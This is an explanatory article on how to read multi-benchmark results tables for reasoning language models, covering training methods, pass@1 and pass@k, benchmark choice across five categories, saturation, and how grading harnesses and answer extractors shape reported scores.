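# How to read multi-benchmark results tables for reasoning models

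## What a results table for a reasoning model contains

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The report that introduces such a model usually summarizes its abilities in one table of percentages. Each row is a model, and each column is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. The questions mostly come from competition mathematics, programming contests, graduate-level science and tests of whether a model follows instructions; some reports add logic puzzles. Journalists and other developers then quote the table, often just one column, as a measure of how well the model reasons.

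The percentages in a results table are roughly like exam marks, but the model's developer chooses the benchmarks, the grading program, the number of attempts and the models used for comparison. Each of these choices can change the numbers in the table.

### How developers train a reasoning model

Much of a reasoning model's accuracy comes from the working it writes before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares the reasoning model of that name with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that mostly answers straight away, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of the problems and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working on each. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem barely improved its score.

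One way to give a model this behaviour is distillation, in which a stronger model writes out solutions and the new model learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek-AI trained existing open models on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It scored 28.9 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, while GPT-4o, one of the best-known models at the time, scored 9.3. On graduate-level science, it scored 33.8 and GPT-4o scored 49.9. A reader who saw only the mathematics columns would have ranked this small model above GPT-4o.

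The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Here the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against test cases. The result of the check is the verifiable reward. In the method that DeepSeek-AI used, the model produces a group of 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a score relative to its group:

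$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. If 4 of the 16 answers are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from the question. Over one such training run the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model without any distillation, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

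Developers of small models often use both methods. In *Ministral 3*, for instance, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) shrank a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, trained the smaller versions to imitate larger ones, and then applied reinforcement learning. A program that can reward answers in training can also mark them in a test, which is one reason the table tends to cover the same subjects as the training.

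Results tables often include models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters. These models are cheap to run, which matters to users with limited hardware. Their developers can rarely claim the best score overall, but they can claim a high score for the model's size. To support that claim, the table needs a column of parameter counts and some rows for much larger models. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model with the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and reports AIME 2025 scores of 78.0 for the Microsoft model and 70.4 for DeepSeek-R1.

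### The VibeThinker-3B table

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social-media company. The team started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model from Alibaba, trained it on solutions by stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science in turn. The rows below come from two tables in the report that share the same layout, though the original tables put the mathematics columns first.

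| Model | Params | Coding | | Knowledge | Instruction | | Mathematics | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | LCBv6 | OJBench | GPQA-D | IFEval | IFBench | AIME25 | AIME26 | HMMT25 | BruMO25 | IMO-Ans |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 51.7 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 46.2 |
| Ministral-3-Reasoning | 14B | 66.0 | 15.1 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 32.3 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 86.7 | 63.4 |
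| GPT-OSS (high) | 120B | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 69.5 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 75.6 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 | 93.4 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 76.4 |
| + CLR | 3B | | | 72.9 | | | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 99.2 | 80.6 |

The AIME columns show scores on the 2025 and 2026 exams of the contest already mentioned. HMMT25 and BruMO25 are also mathematics contests, and IMO-Ans is a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LCBv6 (LiveCodeBench, version 6) and OJBench contain programming problems. GPQA-D (GPQA Diamond) tests graduate-level science. IFEval and IFBench check whether a response follows explicit constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

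The top row lists the category headings. These are the developers' own labels, and they can cover very different amounts of testing. For example, "Mathematics" has five benchmarks under it and "Knowledge" has one. Some reports summarize each category with a single number, called a category subscore, but Xu and colleagues do not.

VibeThinker-3B is the new model, and the other named models are reference models, included for comparison. A row can also specify how a model was run, as with "(high)" after GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, which marks its setting for the longest reasoning.

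The "+ CLR" (Claim-Level Reliability Assessment) row takes this much further. VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to a problem, extracts five key claims from each and then tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with all five intact counts 1 and one with four counts 0.33. The weights of solutions that reach the same final answer are added together, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. The model is the same as in the row above, but it writes at least 32 times as much per answer. A commentary on the report, *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, keeps the CLR figures separate from the ordinary ones, which seems right, especially as Xu and colleagues give no "+ CLR" row for any other model.

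CLR needs final answers that a program can compare with each other, and its row is blank under coding and instruction following. Blanks are also common in the full tables. In the table of leading models, 32 of the 160 cells for reference models are empty, and only three of the sixteen models have a complete row. A blank cell is a missing score and should never count as zero. Because of blanks, averages for two rows may be based on different tests.

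One cell in the excerpt is almost certainly wrong. It gives Phi4-Reasoning-Plus 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, above GPT-OSS. Abdin and colleagues, who built the model, report 69.3; their 81.9 is for OmniMath, a mathematics benchmark in the neighbouring column of their own table. With 69.3 in the cell, VibeThinker-3B moves from 11.7 percentage points behind the Microsoft model to 0.9 ahead, so the slip hurts the people who made it. (A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. Going from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 points, or a relative gain of 25%.)

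Such slips can happen because Xu and colleagues tested only their own model and collected the other scores from published reports, leaderboards and official records. Those scores came from different people using different evaluation harnesses, the software that sends the prompts, sets the sampling options, extracts the answers and marks them. The Ministral row shows the kind of disagreement to expect. The excerpt gives 82.9 on AIME 2025 and 66.0 on LiveCodeBench, while Mistral's own report gives 85.0 and 64.6. The GPQA Diamond scores match.

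### One attempt per question

The score in these cells is usually pass@1, the share of questions that a model would get right, on average, with one attempt at each. It is an average because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so its reasoning and answer can change when it is given the same question again. Evaluators estimate pass@1 by taking several samples (complete answers) for each item (question).

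Suppose a benchmark has three items and the model answers each of them four times. It gets item A right all four times, item B twice and item C never. The shares are 1, 0.5 and 0, and pass@1 is their mean:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 0}{3} = 50\%$$

A single run through this test gets either one or two items right, depending on item B, so it can score 33% or 67% but not 50%. Averaging over samples removes some of that luck, but far from all of the error in the estimate.

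Pass@k is a more generous measure, giving the expected share of items for which at least one of k samples is correct. In the example, pass@4 is 67%, since A and B each have a correct answer among their four samples. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large in practice. DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64.

The labels are not always reliable. *Ministral 3* gives its scores as "pass@16", chosen "to reduce variance". This probably means pass@1 averaged over 16 samples, although the label literally means the best of 16 attempts. Averaging is the standard way to reduce variance, and the scores are close to those that Xu and colleagues print for the same model beside their own pass@1 scores.

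The temperature setting controls how random the samples are. At zero, the model always picks its most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks other tokens more often. DeepSeek-AI found that long answers generated at zero repeated themselves more and that scores varied a lot between versions of a model, so it tested at 0.6. Xu and colleagues used 1.0, with 64 samples per item on most of the mathematics tests, 16 on IMO-Ans and GPQA Diamond, and 8 on code.

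### NVIDIA's before-and-after comparison

The VibeThinker-3B table shows how a small model compares with others. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a July report from the chip maker NVIDIA, mainly shows how much a model improves with further training. The NVIDIA team's starting model, against which they measured improvement, was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model described above. DeepSeek-AI had used only distillation on it and left reinforcement learning to others. The NVIDIA team trained it with reinforcement learning for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight successive runs, on problems from five domains.

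| Domain | Training problems | Tests | Headline gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | six benchmarks, among them AIME 2024 and 2025 | 14.7 |
| Code | 24,000 | six benchmarks, among them LiveCodeBench | 13.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 96 kinds of puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection | 54.8 |
| Science | 25,000 | a subset of GPQA Diamond | 25.1 |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | IFEval | 18.1 |

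The settings were a temperature of 0.6, 16 samples per item and a context window of 32,000 tokens, which has to hold the question, the working and the answer. The team ran the starting model and the other open models under the same settings, so its comparisons don't mix harnesses as those in the VibeThinker-3B table do.

The report gives its headline gains with a per cent sign, but they are percentage points, since each is the difference between two scores. Its introduction also calls all five gains "pass@1 improvements", which fits only mathematics, code and science, where every answer was marked right or wrong. For puzzles and instruction following, the team averaged a score that allows partial credit, so a response that meets only some of its requirements can earn points that it would not earn under pass@1.

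The report also gives inconsistent figures for these gains. Its abstract, introduction and conclusion match the table above, but its results section lists gains of 15.7 points in mathematics, 25.9 in science and 22.0 in instruction following. The report does not explain the difference, which may come from an earlier or later version of the model. This inconsistency is a reason to quote the gains as "about 15" or "about 25", though even that is too precise for instruction following, where the two figures are almost 4 points apart.

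### From one item to a claim

The AIME25 cell for VibeThinker-3B reads 91.4. The contest has 30 problems, and 64 samples of each make 1,920 answers, of which about 1,755 must have been right. Between those answers and a sentence about the model's abilities lie these steps:

1. The developers choose the benchmarks, and with them the kinds of item that count as mathematics or science.
2. The harness extracts a final answer from each sample and marks it.
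3. The marks, averaged over samples and items, give an estimate of pass@1, with some error.
4. That average stands in for everything else about the 1,920 answers, such as which problems the model never solves.
5. Several cells may go into a category subscore or an overall average. In a macro average every benchmark counts equally; in a micro average every item does, so large benchmarks dominate.
6. The developers put the result beside a starting model or larger reference models.
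7. The training may have had contact with the test. The plainest case is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data.
8. Someone draws a conclusion about what the model can do in general.

The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that the model matches others up to 333 times its size on mathematics and coding benchmarks. That multiple fits Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Without CLR, VibeThinker-3B beats Kimi K2.5 on only one of the seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, AIME26, by one point, and trails it on the other six by 4.5 to 16.1 points. With CLR, which uses extra computation, it is ahead on three of the five mathematics tests, level on one and slightly behind on one. The claim therefore holds for mathematics if the extra computation counts. For code there is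 no CLR score, and the closest match among the much larger models is DeepSeek V3.2, which is 224 times the size and scores 80.8 on LiveCodeBench to VibeThinker-3B's 80.2.

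## Which tests are chosen for the five categories

Developers of reasoning models tend to pick from the same fifteen or so tests and sort them under the same headings. The table below describes the main tests and lists each one's score from random guessing and best score so far in 2026.

The best score for GPQA Diamond comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and the one for LiveCodeBench comes from Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*. Both companies test other developers' models. The remaining scores are the highest among the sixteen leading models that Xu and colleagues listed in June 2026, and newer models would probably beat them. A dash means neither Xu and colleagues nor Artificial Analysis lists the test for leading models.

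| Category | Test | Where the items come from | Items | Answer | Guessing | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AMC | US school contest | 25 per paper | number; five options in the original | 20% with options, near 0 without | — |
| | AIME | harder US school contest | 30 a year | integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 96.7 (2025 papers), 95.8 (2026 papers) |
| | MATH-500 | sample of an older contest collection | 500 | number or expression | near 0 | near its ceiling |
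| | OlympiadBench | olympiad mathematics and physics | 8,476 in full; reports use a part | mostly number or expression | near 0 | — |
| | HMMT | Harvard–MIT school tournament | 33 in February 2026 | number or expression | near 0 | 97.9 (2025 contest) |
| | IMO-AnswerBench | olympiad-level problems | 400 | short answer | near 0 | 83.8 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | short hand-written exercises | 164 | Python function | near 0 | — |
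| | LiveCodeBench | programming-contest sites | 1,055 in version 6; fewer in a date window | program | near 0 | 90.5 |
| | APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces, TACO | programming-contest sites | varies with the selection | program | near 0 | — |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | questions written by specialists | 198 | one of four options | 25% | 96.3 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | prompts with checkable constraints | 541 | free text | no fixed rate | 94.3 |
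| | IFBench | prompts with less familiar constraints | 294 | free text | no fixed rate | 76.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Reasoning Gym | about 100 puzzle generators | unlimited; NVIDIA used 9,600 | short text | varies by puzzle | — |
| | ZebraLogic | generated grid puzzles | 1,000 | completed grid | near 0 | — |

### Mathematics

In these tables, "mathematics" means contest problems for teenagers, and the AIME is a typical source. *AIME 2026*, evaluation program documentation from UK Government BEIS, describes the AIME as a three-hour exam for students who qualified through the easier AMC, with 15 problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Two exams a year give the benchmark 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points of the score.

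Every AIME answer is an integer, and only that answer is graded, so a model can earn full marks with a bad argument. HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench have harder problems but are also graded only on the final answer, whereas contestants at the real International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs. A high mathematics score therefore shows that a model can find answers to hard, self-contained problems, but it is weaker evidence that the model can write a proof or spot a mistake in one.

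Mathematics tests vary a lot in difficulty. Ministral's 14-billion-parameter model scores 86.7 on BruMO25, 82.9 on AIME25, 67.1 on HMMT25 and 63.4 on IMO-AnswerBench, so its overall mathematics result depends on which of these a developer includes. The NVIDIA and VibeThinker-3B reports share only one mathematics test, AIME 2025. NVIDIA's other five are AIME 2024, AMC, MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, while the VibeThinker-3B team used newer contests and IMO-AnswerBench.

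Newer contests have a clear advantage because a model cannot have trained on problems that did not exist yet. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives this reason for using AIME 2025, held on February 6 and 12 of that year, and the HMMT contest of February 2026. The HMMT problems come from MathArena, a project that copied them from the official papers and corrected the copies by hand. The advantage is temporary, since a model trained in 2026 may well have trained on AIME 2025 problems with their solutions.

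### Code

The code tests also come from contests, except for HumanEval+, which consists of short exercises that each require one Python function. LiveCodeBench collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and a model's program must produce the right output on a set of test cases. These problems are self-contained, so the model never has to work through a large existing program, which takes up much of a working programmer's time. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) points out that LiveCodeBench also covers only Python.

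LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can count only those newer than a model's training data. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, for example, reports 67.87% on version 6 for problems dated August 1, 2024 to May 1, 2025. The dates matter as much as the version number, but many tables print only "LiveCodeBench v6".

Scores under that label can differ widely. Xu and colleagues report 81.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) measured 69.9 for the same model in *INTELLECT-3*, a report on a 106-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. Different date windows or settings could explain part of this gap. A window that closed in May 2025 no longer offers much protection against contamination for models trained in 2026.

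Two sets of contest problems can rank the same models differently. Besides LiveCodeBench, Xu and colleagues used 32 LeetCode problems from contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, with four attempts at each. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of the 128 attempts and GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, passed 98, so the smaller model led by almost 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, GLM-5 leads by 5.3 points. Thirty-two problems are too few to settle which model is better at contest programming, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat a single code column as a measure of overall coding ability.

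### Science

The science category often consists of one test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, these are the questions from a larger set that expert validators answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. In one question, the solver is given the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. This requires remembering how lifetime limits the precision of an energy and then doing a short calculation.

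NVIDIA lists this test under "STEM reasoning", while Xu and colleagues list it under "Knowledge" and treat VibeThinker-3B's low score on it as a sign that small models store fewer facts. The sample item requires both knowledge and reasoning, and readers can't tell from the overall score which one a model lacked. The score is also weak evidence of how well a model does scientific work such as designing an experiment or interpreting messy data.

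NVIDIA's evidence is narrower still, because its headline gain in STEM reasoning comes only from a public file called GPQA-diamond-ClaudeR1. The file is a "curated subset" of GPQA Diamond, and the report doesn't include the number of questions or the rule for selecting them. The selection could have made the test easier or harder, so the result is hard to compare with other GPQA Diamond scores.

Artificial Analysis gives human scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. These figures fit the larger GPQA set from which the Diamond questions come, but they can't be right for the Diamond questions themselves. If at most one in three non-experts got each Diamond question right, their average can't exceed 33.3%, and the selection also raises the experts' average well above 65%. A score of 70% on GPQA Diamond therefore doesn't show that a model beats experts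 on the same questions.

Guessing matters more here than in the other categories. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

NVIDIA's starting model scores 33.8%, which gives $k$ = 12%, and GPT-4o scores 49.9%, which gives $k$ = 33%. With this correction, GPT-4o's result goes from about one and a half times the starting model's to almost three times. The correction is rough, since a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

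### Instruction following

IFEval tests whether a model follows rules that a program can check. If a prompt asks for an essay on machine learning in exactly three paragraphs, a three-paragraph essay can pass even if every sentence in it is false. The category's name suggests a much broader test of whether a model does what its user wants.

IFBench works the same way but uses 58 constraints that are meant to be unfamiliar to models. In the VibeThinker-3B tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B are almost level on IFEval, at 89.8 and 89.5, but score 36.1 and 69.5 on IFBench. The most likely explanation is that some models have been trained on the kinds of constraint in IFEval without learning to handle new ones.

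NVIDIA tested only on IFEval, after training on synthetic prompts in a similar format. Its gain of about 20 points could be mostly from practice with that format, and an IFBench score would have helped determine whether it was.

### Logic puzzles

Reasoning Gym is a collection of about 100 programs, each of which can generate any number of puzzles of one kind. NVIDIA used 96 of them and tested on 100 puzzles from each. "Logic" is a loose label, because the collection also includes games such as the Rubik's Cube and tasks in algebra, arithmetic, geometry and graph theory, some of which would fit just as well under mathematics.

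An average over the 96 kinds also hides very uneven progress. Training made NVIDIA's model accurate on many of the simple algebra and arithmetic tasks, where the starting model had lost marks partly by putting its answers in the wrong format. In harder groups, including games and grid-pattern puzzles, the model often made no meaningful progress.

Zebra puzzles are closer to what most people would call logic. The solver gets a row of houses or people and a list of clues, and must work out who has which attribute. ZebraLogic contains 1,000 puzzles of various sizes. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes there are $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, so five houses and five attributes give $120^5$, or about 25 billion. A model can't check them all, so it has to use the clues to eliminate most of them.

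*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) mixes logic puzzles with other problems that need only school-level knowledge. One puzzle lines up five strangers by age and gives 15 facts about their clothes, shoes, ages and home regions. The set has 365 original problems and 1,095 variants. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 62.8%, partly because Liu and colleagues removed problems that top models solved easily. The set still separates Gemini 3 Pro from Kimi K2.5, which scored 56.4%, although the two are practically tied on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, with 96.0 and 96.1.

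The VibeThinker-3B tables have no logic category, so they don't show whether the model's skill in contests carries over to logic puzzles.

### Why developers choose these tests

The most practical reason for choosing these tests is that a program can mark nearly all of the answers. Reports on reasoning models use many samples per item, and having people read thousands of long solutions would be slow and expensive.

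The tests also match the training rewards, very closely in *Scaling Up RL*. NVIDIA took its code problems for training from a dataset by a project called PRIME, and four of its six code tests come from that project's validation set. The puzzles for training and testing came from the same 96 generators. Testing a model on new examples of the tasks it was trained on is a reasonable way to check whether the training worked. But the gain on puzzles, the largest in the report, doesn't show how the model would do on kinds of puzzle that weren't in its training.

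Training doesn't fully determine the choice, though. Senghaas and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, code, science and 29 kinds of logic task, and also on web research and software engineering. Their results table has AIME 2024 and 2025, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and two broad exams, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It has no column for logic, web research or software engineering, even though the introduction claims that the model beats larger ones on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks". (Agentic tasks are those in which a model takes a series of actions, usually with tools.)

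Habit probably explains much of the choice of tests. The NVIDIA team states that its mathematics suite follows two earlier projects, DeepScaleR and SimpleRL. A familiar test also has published scores for dozens of other models, so a developer doesn't have to run them all. Xu and colleagues relied on published scores for every reference model in their main tables. A new test might measure reasoning better, but few other models would have published scores on it.

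Developers can also choose tests that suit their model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 lack scores on MATH-500 and MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam, while Indian models show their strongest results on these two tests. The paper attributes many of the missing scores to the tests having become too easy, but adds that developers can also leave out a test because of cost or marketing. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

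### What the suite leaves out

A model can do well in all five categories without ever reading a long document or using a tool. Artificial Analysis, whose overall index now includes none of the tests in the table above, runs many evaluations of the missing skills:

- **Long documents.** AA-LCR requires a model to combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The items in the usual suite fit on a page or so, and the length is in the model's own working.
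- **Factual recall.** AA-Omniscience has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its score also takes account of how often a model makes up an answer. GPQA Diamond offers four options, so it gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.
- **Tool use.** Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer.
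- **Open-ended writing.** No test in the suite measures whether a text is clear, persuasive or pleasant to read. AA-Briefcase covers a little of this by having AI judges compare the analysis and presentation of business documents.

Multi-step professional work is perhaps the largest omission. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are far harder than the AIME's. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, where a model must examine a client's records, notice what the client overlooked and prepare reliable tax work, the same model passes 4.8% of attempts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria, so a fairly good tax return can count as a failure. Surge AI also designed and ran the test. Even so, mathematics scores alone would not have predicted these results.

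### Ceilings

A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, so it can no longer show which of them is better. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench on new models for this reason. On its final GPQA Diamond list, 26 of the 138 models score above 90%, and only three questions separate first place from fifth.

A test becomes worse at separating models well before scores reach 100%. Epoch AI, a research group, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating a model's general capability to its score on each test. A small improvement in capability raises the score by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current score. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same improvement raises a score of 95% about a fifth as much as a score of 50%. The curve is just as flat near zero, so a test that is far too hard separates models as poorly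 as one that is far too easy.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are bunched together but still have room above them, the term is stagnation. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the expected noise in that gap:

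$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items. An index close to 1 means that noise could easily account for the gap, and 0.7 or above counts as high. For GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's first and fifth scores are 95.45% and 93.94%. The gap is 0.015 and the noise term, with $n$ = 198, is 0.084, so the index is 0.97.

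By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The exact count is somewhat doubtful because it depends on how the noise term is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used $\sqrt{n}$ in that term, where the ordinary formula for sampling error has $n$, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. With $n$, the index for GPQA Diamond drops to 0.64, which is only "moderate". When they checked this choice, just 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

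The study also found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, in which more items mean less noise and a lower index. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated on average, but the difference between age groups was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to learn much from.

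For a reader of a results table, it matters more whether a test can separate the models in that table. The table below is based on scores from the VibeThinker-3B report. For each test, it uses the five best scores among the ten small reference models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and the five best among the sixteen leading models. It uses the corrected GPQA Diamond score for Phi4-Reasoning-Plus.

| Test | Small models, fifth to first | Spread | Leading models, fifth to first | Spread |
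|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 72.9–82.9 | 10.0 | 94.1–96.7 | 2.6 |
| HMMT25 | 55.5–73.8 | 18.3 | 94.8–97.9 | 3.1 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 51.6–63.4 | 11.8 | 80.9–83.8 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.8–72.0 | 15.2 | 84.8–87.4 | 2.6 |
| OJBench | 15.6–25.9 | 10.3 | 41.5–58.8 | 17.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.8–78.8 | 13.0 | 87.5–91.9 | 4.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9–89.8 | 11.9 | 92.6–94.3 | 1.7 |
| IFBench | 32.3–59.2 | 26.9 | 73.1–76.5 | 3.4 |

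Every test still separates the small models by at least 10 points, but only OJBench separates the leading models by that much. OJBench is also the only test that is nearly too hard for the weakest small model, SmolLM3, which scores 5.2 on it. IMO-AnswerBench and IFBench look more stagnant than saturated, because the leading models' scores are close together but well below 100.

When the leading models' scores are bunched together, their order is close to arbitrary. *MathArena* (2025) gives a range of possible ranks beside each model's score on CMIMC, another mathematics contest. Nine models, with scores from 90.83% to 95.83%, could each rank first. The scores still separate these leaders from a weaker model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 77.50% and could rank no higher than 18th.

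Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the tests. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and contamination. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 97%, and a model that scores higher has probably learned some of the wrong answers or been lucky.

A small model can also appear level with a large one more easily when the top scores are close to a test's maximum. VibeThinker-3B is 0.9 points behind the best leading model on IFEval and 1.5 behind on AIME26, where the leading models have little room to score higher. It is 20.2 points behind on OJBench, where they have more room.

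## How an answer is turned into a mark

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens on one AIME problem, and the harness scores the response as 1 or 0. The harness inserts the question into a prompt template, lets the model write until it finishes or reaches a token limit, looks for a final answer and compares it with the key. A model can lose the mark at any of these steps, sometimes even when its reasoning was sound.

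### Boxed answers in mathematics

In one AIME 2024 problem, a row of eight circles of radius 34, or of 2,024 circles of radius 1, fits along one side of a triangle. The radius of the triangle's inscribed circle is a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and the problem asks for *m* + *n*. The radius is 192/5, so the correct answer is 197. For mathematics, the template in *Scaling Up RL* adds an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents.

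A typical harness reads the last box in the response. If the correct answer is 197, `\boxed{197}` scores 1. `\boxed{192/5}` scores 0, although the model has done all the geometry and only had to add 192 and 5. A response that ends "so the answer is 197" without a box also scores 0 if the harness reads only boxes.

AIME answers are integers, which are easy to compare, but many other tests have answers such as 1/2, which a model may write as 0.5 or 2/4. A symbolic checker parses the model's answer and the answer key and works out whether they are equal. The NVIDIA team used two such checkers for its mathematics rewards and accepted an answer if either of them did. This credits some right answers that one checker can't parse, but also any wrong answer that either checker accepts by mistake. Some evaluators add a tolerance. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) accepted numbers within 1% of the key on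 Minerva Math in *Where and What to Reward?*, a study of how training on one kind of task affects others.

The answer to an olympiad problem can be a family of functions or a condition on *n*, and two correct versions may be written so differently that a parser cannot match them. Xu and colleagues therefore marked VibeThinker-3B's mathematics answers with both a symbolic checker, math-verify, and a language model acting as a judge. They had not used both for their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

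A judge can recognize an equivalent answer in an unusual form, but it can also accept a wrong answer that resembles the key. Xu and colleagues don't say which model was the judge or what happened when it disagreed with math-verify. This matters most when scores are close. VibeThinker-3B leads GPT-OSS-120B by 0.8 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which is about three of the 400 problems, and someone else marked GPT-OSS's answers.

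### Programs and hidden tests

For code, the harness finds the program in the response, usually between triple backticks, and runs it on test cases the model has not seen. In training, the NVIDIA team set a program's reward to the fraction of tests it passed, or to zero if it failed to compile or took more than five seconds. In the results table, a program gets a mark only if it passes every test. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 in training and 0 in the table. The stricter rule seems fair, since a programming contest would also reject that program.

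A formatting fault can change a score substantially. Yin and colleagues found that their starting model, Qwen3-8B, often wrote a backslash and the letter n where its program needed a line break, so Python could not run the program. Converting these characters into real line breaks raised the model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, from 9.8 to 43.1. The same repair added at most 0.8 points for the versions trained with verifiable rewards. Without the repair, the gain from training would have looked more than 32 points larger.

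### Finding a letter

A multiple-choice key is a single letter, but the extractor, a part of the harness, still has to find the model's choice in its response. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model ends with `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives a mark only to the second.

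Lyu ran five extractors on the same stored responses to 500 of these questions. The gain from training depended almost entirely on where the extractor looked:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| The last box only (two extractors, with the same result) | +30.6 |
| A box or an explicit statement such as "the answer is B" (Lyu's own extractor) | +9.8 |
| A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
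| A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

The last extractor comes from a harness whose prompt asks for such a line, but Lyu's prompts did not. Lyu also thinks 9.8 is too high, because that extractor misses some answers that the starting model wrote in full on a separate line. The true improvement on these questions was probably small.

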